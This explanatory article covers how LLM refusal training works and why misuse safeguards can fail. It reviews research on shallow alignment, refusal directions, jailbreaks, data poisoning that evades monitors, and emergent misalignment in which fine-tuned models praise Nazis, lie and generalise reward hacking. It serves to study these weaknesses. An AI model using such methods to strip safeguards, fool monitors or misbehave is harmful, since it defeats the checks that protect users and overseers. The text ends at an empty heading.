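# Why developers cannot fully control or predict AI model behaviour, and what this means for safeguards against misuse

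## What the claim is and how a model comes to refuse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents all run on such models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on enormous collections of writing, then train them further to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. Developers can make a model refuse most of these requests but not yet all of them, and they have trouble predicting how often it will fail. Many researchers conclude that misuse safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, may fail when someone deliberately tries to get around them.

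### From predicting text to refusing

Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe language models as complex machines for calculating probabilities. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

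P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In this procedure, a model refuses when it assigns a higher probability to the opening words of a refusal than to those of a compliant answer, and these probabilities change whenever the prompt changes. The procedure contains no rule such as "never explain how to make a nerve agent".

A model's responses come from its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the stages of training that set those numbers. The first and by far the largest is pretraining. The model works through billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights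 to reduce its errors. The result is a "base model" that has absorbed much of what the text covered, which can include virology and computer intrusion. Developers do not fully know what is in the training data. Ji and colleagues point out that the datasets often run to hundreds of terabytes, too much for anyone to inspect.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a set of answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first model. Human ranking is slow and costly, so some developers use AI for part of the work. According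 to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, the company's model Claude uses a written statement of its intended values to produce training data, including conversations, responses and rankings.

Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically by showing it such requests paired with refusals. The developer has to identify the harmful requests, and the model has to generalise from them to requests that were not in its training data. It can generalise too broadly and refuse harmless questions, or too narrowly and comply with harmful ones. Reward models have a similar weakness, because they learn from the answers people ranked and may score answers inaccurately in situations that no rater saw.

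### Suppression and removal

A model that refuses may have lost the ability to help, or it may only have become unlikely to use it. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues for treating control over a model's capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, puts this distinction near the centre of its case. Suppression makes a model unlikely to show an ability it still has, while removal eliminates the ability, so that no prompt can bring it out.

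On their reading of the research, refusal training and learning from preferences mostly suppress abilities. So do methods that steer the model's internal activity while it runs, because they don't change the weights. Two other approaches aim to remove abilities. One filters dangerous material out of the training data, and the other, "unlearning", is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Neither is fully reliable, since filters miss documents and several experiments have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that later came back. A model might also work out a dangerous procedure again from harmless facts that nobody deleted. Testers struggle to tell suppression from removal, because an ability that doesn't appear in a test may be either absent or suppressed.

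This position paper relies on other people's experiments, but it separates the two goals for a practical reason. Alignment, in the sense of following human intentions and values, depends on context. A question about pathogens may be proper in a classroom and alarming elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Siddiqui and colleagues want some abilities to be off limits in every context. They concede that the knowledge behind those abilities is often the same knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

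### One request through a deployed system

Few users of commercial chatbots interact with a model alone. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with other software. Suppose a user asks such a system how to make a nerve agent.

An input filter may check the request first. This is usually a classifier, either a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal state, which flags harmful text. If it flags the request, the user sees a warning or a refusal and the main model never receives the question. Otherwise the request goes to the main model, preceded by a "system prompt", a set of instructions from the company. Refusal training should make the model likely to refuse. If it starts to comply anyway, an output filter checks the text and can block or redact it before the user sees it. The company also monitors accounts, using automated flags, human moderators and reports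 from other users to help it find suspicious accounts and close them. Monitoring can come too late to stop a single answer, but it can cover many conversations, which helps because a user may spread a harmful task over several that look innocent.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a similar arrangement, with policies, influence on training, testing, real-time enforcement and monitoring for new kinds of misuse. Stacking safeguards in this way is usually called defence-in-depth. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and they miss independently, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. But the layers may not miss independently, since a disguise that gets a request past the input filter may well get it past the model too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cite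 research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several of them.

### What a misuser can reach

The number of these layers a misuser faces depends on their access. Someone who can only send prompts faces all of them. They can change only the wording of the input, and the company can monitor, limit or ban their account.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning. A customer supplies examples, and the provider retrains a copy of the model on them and hosts the result. The weights stay on the provider's computers, so filters and monitoring can stay in place, and the provider can inspect the examples before using them. But the customer now influences the weights, where the tendency to refuse is stored.

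A person who holds a model's weights has the most freedom. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and a thief who copied a closed model's weights would be in much the same position. The holder can, unobserved, run the model without any filter and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot recall a model after release or make people who have already copied it install a fix. Suppression offers little protection in these cases, and Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the most robust defence for open-weight models is to control what they learn in the first place.

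### The argument

Here, a developer has *control* over a behaviour if it can make that behaviour hold on all relevant inputs, for example by ensuring that the model gives no useful help with nerve agents, however a person asks. A developer can *predict* a behaviour if it can say beforehand how often the behaviour will fail. Full control makes prediction possible, because the failure rate is then zero. Prediction without control is also possible, and is common in engineering. A manufacturer may know that one component in a million will crack without knowing which. But a failure rate applies only to a particular set of inputs, so a rate measured on ordinary users' questions may not hold for questions from someone looking for a failure.

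The case against relying on safeguards then goes as follows.

1. Training fixes a model's behaviour only on samples of the inputs it could receive.
2. Testing, too, covers only samples.
3. A misuser can choose inputs outside both.
4. The harmful ability is still present in the model.
5. So a safeguard that works on average may fail when it matters.

Steps 1 and 2 rest on counting. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, and training and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But this does not show that a model will go wrong on the rest. A pocket calculator correctly adds numbers that nobody has tried on it, because its designers understand the mechanism. Whether a language model's refusals generalise as dependably is an empirical question, and so far they have not. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues give the example of safeguards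 that fail when a user writes in a language uncommon in the training data.

Step 3 is also empirical, since it concerns what people can find and how much effort it takes. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and this supports the step. The step is weaker when a company closes accounts after a few suspicious attempts. Step 4 is the most open to change. It is true of models whose developers rely on refusal training alone, but it would be false of a model that had never acquired the ability or had actually had it removed.

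Step 5 follows logically from the other four, but only if it includes the word "may". It is easy to underrate the difference between a safeguard that works on average and one that works when it matters. If a safeguard stops 93 attempts in 100 and the attempts are independent, a person who makes ten has about an even chance of getting through at least once, and for some kinds of harm one success is enough. Only measurement can establish how likely such a success is for a given model and a given harm.

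### Who holds it, and how strongly

The first four steps have wide support. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended or offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They contrast this with mature safety-critical industries, where products must often meet numerical reliability thresholds. They also note progress, with many leading models now resisting most of the older jailbreak methods that the report describes.

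The same group is more guarded about what this means for safeguards. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues judge that sophisticated actors can get around current safeguards, that effectiveness varies with the setting, and that developers often apply them inconsistently. Their best-known figure is that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. It comes from developers' own reports on "prompt injection" attacks against models released up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to how today's best-defended systems handle, say, questions about weapons. Overall, they conclude that the protection safeguards give "remains uncertain", with significant disagreement over whether current approaches are sufficient.

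Later statements are blunter. In July 2026, the United Nations published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, whose central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September, Bengio told governments in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the leading companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admit to. He was speaking mainly about AI agents that had acted against instructions, a problem that differs from misuse but has some of the same causes. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the speech and the two reports are not three independent sources.

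*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* words the claim most strongly. It is a 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. The memo argues that modern AIs are "grown" by automated processes and not designed by anyone, so developers can only patch faults by trial and error. In one of its examples, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, tried rewording the system prompt and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. This is good evidence that developers predict model behaviour poorly. MIRI also states, without citing measurements, that a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI to date, often within hours of release. It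 is plausible that every model has had some jailbreak, but the claim that a few words always suffice fits badly with the progress that the International AI Safety Report describes. Misuse is a side issue for MIRI, which mentions jailbreaks as an early sign that superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

Developers can accept most of this and still answer that a safeguard need only be good enough. Several now refer in their risk policies to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from aviation and nuclear engineering. Some developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Siddiqui and colleagues, who do not defend the status quo, similarly argue that even imperfect removal makes a harmful ability harder to get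 at, and that most realistic misusers have limited time, money and skill.

This answer deserves to be taken seriously, because no security measure stops every attacker. But because it gives up on full control, it depends more on prediction. To call a safeguard good enough, a developer has to know roughly how often it will fail, against whom, and how much harm would follow. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks lacked clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to that level.

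## What post-training changes inside a model

Post-training mostly changes how likely a model is to give an answer, without removing its ability to do so. For one common method, this follows from a short calculation. For other methods, the evidence comes from researchers who have looked inside models for what produces refusals.

### The optimum of reward training

The calculation is about reinforcement learning with a reward model. If a developer trained only for high scores, the model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem that Siddiqui and colleagues, like many others, call reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For each prompt, training then tries to maximise

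average reward − λ × KL(new model, old model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. λ sets how strongly training penalises the new model for differing from the old one.

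The best possible solution gives every answer this probability:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / λ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best solution, call the right-hand side the target. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives reward = λ × log(target / old probability) + λ × log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the first expression, the old probabilities cancel and leave

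λ × log Z − λ × KL(new model, target)

The first term does not depend on the new model. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when the new model matches the target exactly, so the target is the optimum.

Because an exponential is never zero, the new model can still give any answer the old model could, though training may have made that answer far less likely. This kind of training also cannot add an answer that the old model could never have given. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar view from research on reasoning, in which reinforcement learning changed how often models used existing skills but did not give them new ones. The paper extends this to safety by argument, and concludes that safety training only suppresses harmful abilities.

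A nonzero probability proves little by itself, because 10⁻⁵⁰ is as good as zero for any practical purpose. The important quantity is the size of the multiplier on a particular request, which depends on how much better a refusal scores than a harmful answer.

Suppose λ is 1 and the starting model, asked for something dangerous, gives a harmful answer half the time and refuses the other half. With only two kinds of answer, Z drops out and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

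new odds of harm = old odds of harm × exp(−gap / λ)

The gap is the refusal's score minus the harmful answer's score. If the gap is 10, the probability of the harmful answer falls from 50% to about 0.005%, or one answer in 22,000. For an unfamiliar request, perhaps in a language that none of the human raters read, the gap might be only 2, which leaves the harmful answer with a probability of about 12%. That is some 2,600 times the risk, with the same starting model, the same penalty and perfect training in both cases. The developer could reduce the 12% to about 2% by halving λ, which has the same effect as doubling every gap, but this would also double the influence of every mistake in the reward model.

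The reward model sets the gap, as the example assumes, only on prompts that came up in training. On any other prompt, the trained model has to generalise. Developers can still use the formula in reverse to calculate the gap from the two models' probabilities, but the result describes what the model learned and doesn't let them choose it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method without a separate reward model, relies on this reversed formula.

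### Where the formula does not apply

The formula describes perfect optimisation, and real training falls short of it in several ways. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. These methods specify only the difference between the two answers' probabilities, so training can raise both or lower both. An unwanted answer may therefore become more likely even as the gap between it and the preferred answer widens.

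*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points to two further problems. The reward model learns from one set of answers, then scores answers from a model that keeps changing. In practice, the software also estimates the penalty from samples and caps extreme values, which leaves an error that more data does not remove.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that training can identify the best answer to a prompt quickly while the probabilities of the other answers are still settling. The paper is not about misuse, but its result is relevant because those other probabilities, which don't matter to most users, affect whether someone who keeps resampling in the hope of a harmful answer will get one.

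Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers and none on the rest. Some developers do train this way, particularly on tasks where a program can check the answer. The formula also doesn't cover teaching by example, the simplest form of refusal training. Post-training can therefore, in principle, reduce an answer's probability to zero. In practice neither method does, because training stops after a limited number of steps and language models compute their probabilities with a function whose output is always positive. Even if an answer's probability is close to zero on the training prompts, it may be higher on other prompts.

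### The first few words of an answer

The formula describes whole answers and does not show which words of an answer, or which parts of the network, change most. Four studies from 2024 strongly influenced how researchers think about this, but they used models that are now several generations old, so their findings are only of historical interest unless later work has repeated them.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma one opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then fed harmful answers to the same instructions into each chat model and its base model, one token at a time, and compared the probabilities the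 two models gave to the next token. These probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, which Qi and colleagues call "shallow" safety alignment.

They also showed why a shallow change can be enough. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers began the model's reply with a refusal, those rates fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the wording. In the ordinary text that base models are trained on, words like "I apologize, but I cannot" are rarely followed by the requested help, so post-training can make a model look safe just by making such an opening likely.

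The probability of a whole answer is a product, so it can be split in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training that makes the first factor tiny makes the product tiny, even if the second stays close to one. Similarly, the reward formula reweights the possible continuations of a fixed opening by exp(reward / λ), so if they all have the same reward, the weights cancel and the new model continues exactly as the old one would have. A related proof in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) shows that the training signal concentrates on the positions in an answer where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them.

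But a model that has begun a harmful answer can still stop. Suppose that before post-training, a model would stop once in a thousand times, and that stopping scores 10 points more than continuing. With λ at 1, a perfectly trained model would stop about 96% of the time. These numbers are invented, but real models did worse. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama chat model between 5 and 40 tokens into a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of tests, a weakness that several kinds of jailbreak exploit.

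They think this happens because training hardly ever covers these situations. People don't write examples that start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. And once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training corrects little there. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each next token. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rises quickly but to nearer one half, which they describe as a softer version of the assumption. The measurements support the explanation on a newer model but do not repeat the comparison of a chat model with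 its base model.

Shallowness is avoidable, though. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests, often placing the refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's general ability. When they started the retrained model partway into a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in only 3% to 5% of tests. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

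"Shallow" also describes a model's output better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer goes on, the model's internal activity becomes easier to distinguish from its activity during a harmless one. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the formatting tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much fainter in the words of the answer itself. So a model may continue a harmful answer even when its internal activity contains a usable signal that something has gone wrong.

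### One direction or several

As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes on a list of numbers, called activations. This list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in the numbers that can be stronger or weaker.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and in each model found one direction that affected refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refusals dropped sharply when the researchers suppressed this direction. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga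 because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Suppressing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. The models gave harmful answers without being taught anything new, which is some of the clearest evidence that refusal training had suppressed those answers rather than removed them. The basic finding has also held up on later models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using a different set of prompts, and checked that it worked as expected with the same two kinds of intervention.

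*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that suggest refusal may involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so a jailbreak can stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

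In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some refusals were on safety grounds, and others were on the grounds that the model lacked an ability, the question was incomplete, or the model should not give professional advice. The directions for these refusals were clearly different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

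Yet strengthening almost any of these directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they phrased the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction, however, left in place 30% to 50% of the refusals of unanswerable or incomplete questions. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles. They make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where the mechanism may be more redundant.

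Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that base models already refuse a fair number of requests, and that refusal directions carry over between a chat model and its base model. This fits the reward formula, since post-training seems to have made an existing behaviour much more common.

### How much of the network refusal uses

Unlike activations, which change with every prompt, a model's weights stay fixed after training. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues studied which weights refusal depends on in the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Refusing the right requests also takes general ability, because a model has to interpret a request correctly before it can identify it as a request for help with fraud. The researchers therefore estimated how much each weight mattered for refusals and,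 separately, for ordinary tasks, then looked for weights that mattered only for refusals.

These made up about 3% of the total. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while performance on ordinary tasks held up fairly well. The 90% figure calls for some caution, because the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, whether or not it would have helped anyone. The 3% figure comes from Llama-2 and may not hold for other language models.

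More recently, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration by measuring how sensitive a model's answers are to small changes in its weights. For refusals, the most sensitive direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for science questions. The paper estimates that refusals depended on about 8 important directions and science questions on 11, so the difference is one of degree.

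Guo and colleagues think of refusal as a step near the end of the network that routes an internal signal of harm towards either a refusal or an answer. In a model that had lost much of its tendency to refuse after further training on harmless examples, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but a compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the model's responses with a refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights, much as it had helped the base models in Qi and colleagues' experiment.

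In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) report a seemingly opposite result. They studied five Llama and Qwen models of between 1 and 7 billion parameters and identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Further training on harmful material involved these directions no differently from further training on mathematics, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. In both cases, changes along these directions had more effect than changes along the same number of random directions, making the models better at mathematics after mathematical training and more harmful after harmful training.

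In a second test, the researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. They also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping activations, and concluded that no linear subspace, or set of directions, holds safety by itself.

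These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues found a pattern that controls whether a model refuses, which can exist even when two sets of points overlap, because their averages can still differ. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the changes that make a model safe can be separated from those that make it useful. Refusal may have a distinct control that relies on parts of the network used for other tasks, as a light switch relies on a house's shared wiring. If so, a small change could disrupt refusal, and developers could not protect it by sealing off one part of the network.

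The disagreement over weights is more direct. Wei and colleagues say they isolated weights that matter for safety and hardly affect general ability, but Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that such a separation exists. Neither result rules out the other, because Wei and colleagues used examples of refusals to pick out individual weights and fine-grained components, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested the broad directions of change that training had produced.

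### Reversion towards pretraining

Pretraining uses vastly more data than post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes post-training easy to undo. (This is a Peking University group, unconnected with the Georgetown primer.) They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and compare two datasets within it to two springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. In the same way, when new training disturbs a model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

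change in fit ∝ 1 / size of dataset

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, the model's fit to the safety data would change about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper calls this "elasticity". Its theorem assumes that the model learns all the data together, but developers train in stages, so the theorem is better read as a simplified description of the process than as a prediction.

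Their experiments are more modest. In the first, they saved three versions of a model at successive points in its post-training, then tested whether it was easier to train an earlier version to imitate a later one or the reverse. Training the later version to imitate the earlier one was easier in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. With the safety data, however, some differences were tiny, such as a training error of 0.2320 against 0.2327.

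In the second, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, followed by a much smaller number of unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But that comparison covers only three model sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and three stages in the pretraining of one small model. It is not yet known whether the effect keeps growing at the scale of today's leading models, a question they leave to future work. Guo and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal survives inside a weakened model also suggests that post-training is easy to disturb, but it does not show that the disturbed model has returned to its pretrained state.

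### Reasoning before answering

In the chat models of 2024, the first words of an answer usually determined whether the model complied or refused. Many newer models write out their reasoning first. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains such a model to recall a written safety policy and work out how it applies before answering. This could make safety training deeper, because the decision would no longer depend on a few words and because reasoning from a policy might carry over better to unfamiliar requests, where the reward gap in the earlier example was so small.

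There is some evidence for the first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request and state a decision before it responds. Its probabilities differ from those of the same model without this training throughout the assessment, and most around the decision. After that, the two models gradually converge. So the training affects more than the opening words, but mostly by moving the decision into a longer stretch of text. If the assessment is wrong, the rest of the answer may have little more protection than before.

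The evidence on the second is less settled. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model. We would expect this from the reward formula, which applies equally well when the reasoning and answer are treated as one long output. Harmful outputs that the base model could produce therefore become rarer but do not disappear. Reasoning can help a great deal if it widens the gap on requests that training never covered, but researchers have to measure whether it does.

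A more radical option is to start safety training earlier, during pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text with a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after roughly every hundred words. The models made the same checks as they wrote and could stop partway through an answer. They resisted attacks better than both a model with ordinary pretraining and an existing model whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data.

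In a smaller experiment with made-up medical facts, the researchers gave models a harmful question and the start of an answer. A model trained on filtered data completed the answer harmfully in 30.6% of cases, compared with 7.6% for a model that also learned to make regular checks. The checks did not reduce accuracy on harmless questions. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and to use the method a developer would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage.

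## Why training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere

The examples used in post-training rarely determine how a model will generalise, because many rules can fit them equally well. Researchers call this underdetermination. A developer chooses the examples and the rewards, but not which of these rules the model learns. Training can therefore change behaviour that nobody meant to change, or fail to fix the behaviour it was aimed at.

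### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer teaches a model when to refuse by training it on examples in English. Some are requests for help making a weapon, each paired with a refusal, and the rest are everyday questions, each paired with an answer. The model could learn to refuse whenever an answer would help someone cause serious harm (rule A) or whenever a request names a weapon (rule B).

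| Request | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| In training: how to make a nerve agent | refuse | refuse |
| In training: how to bake bread | answer | answer |
| New: first aid after exposure to a nerve agent | answer | refuse |
| New: how to make the same chemical, with no weapon named | refuse | answer |

Both rules score perfectly in training, so the reward does not favour the one the developer wanted. A model that has learned rule B will turn away a paramedic and help a poisoner who leaves out the name.

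Counting the possible rules shows how loosely examples constrain a model. A request can be described by three yes-or-no properties: whether it names a weapon, whether an answer would do harm, and whether it is in English. These give eight kinds of request. A rule specifies whether to refuse or answer each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The training examples settle the response to only two kinds, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit them perfectly. Adding the first-aid question to the training set would eliminate rule B and halve the number to 32. Real requests have far more than three properties, and each extra property doubles the number of kinds.

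Refusal training works as well as it does because a model does not learn just any rule that fits its training examples. Pretraining has already given it some concept of harm, and some rules are easier to learn than others. But developers influence which rule it learns only indirectly, and they could not identify that rule by asking more test questions of the same two kinds. "Rule" here is shorthand for a pattern in the model's responses, since the network need not contain anything as tidy as A or B.

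### Lessons that spread too far

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the 2025 team fine-tuned a model on examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user had not requested and was not warned about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

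The team also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on that version showed no broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The misbehaviour therefore seemed to come from what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote the code, rather than from the flawed code alone.

Later experiments have reproduced the main result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training GPT-4o on the insecure code raised misalignment on all six of its benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 13.4 on the paper's own alignment test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained in the same way on secure code, to control for the effect of coding examples in general. Alignment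 fell after the insecure training in all four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B.

One possible explanation is underdetermination, since the training examples fit both "put security flaws in code" and "be the kind of assistant that harms the people it works for". Dubiński and colleagues mention a common interpretation along these lines, that narrow training shifts the whole persona, or character, that a model adopts as an assistant. The educational control is consistent with this interpretation, because a helpful assistant could have written the same code for a teacher.

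In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could steer a model towards the narrower rule. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and did not find a strong example. They also found that training shifted the model's internal activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which helps explain how narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere. The effect varied between questions, and the model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would affect.

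Mixing harmless examples into the training data can leave misbehaviour that standard tests miss. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the coding examples, the rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. Training on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code gave similar results, with models that could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained coding cues. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational control, which had seemed harmless, also misbehaved when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

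In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. One training set was 20% fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 80% harmless dishes without fish. After training on this set, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, a difference few developers would think to test for.

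These experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. Emergent misalignment is relevant to misuse, even though the users in these tests asked innocent questions and were not misusing the model, because it shows that the subject of training examples can be a poor indicator of where their effects will appear.

Training on mild misconduct can also make a model more likely to commit serious misconduct. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, an online research post, training on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. The tasks were synthetic and had much the same structure, so this was a smaller generalisation than the one from Python to Nazism.

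Developers screen training data for harmful content, but data that looks harmless can still have these effects. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured Claude, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences.

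*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a stranger result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate sequences of numbers, and discarded any output containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned, even though a person reading them would have found nothing to remove.

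### Lessons that do not spread far enough

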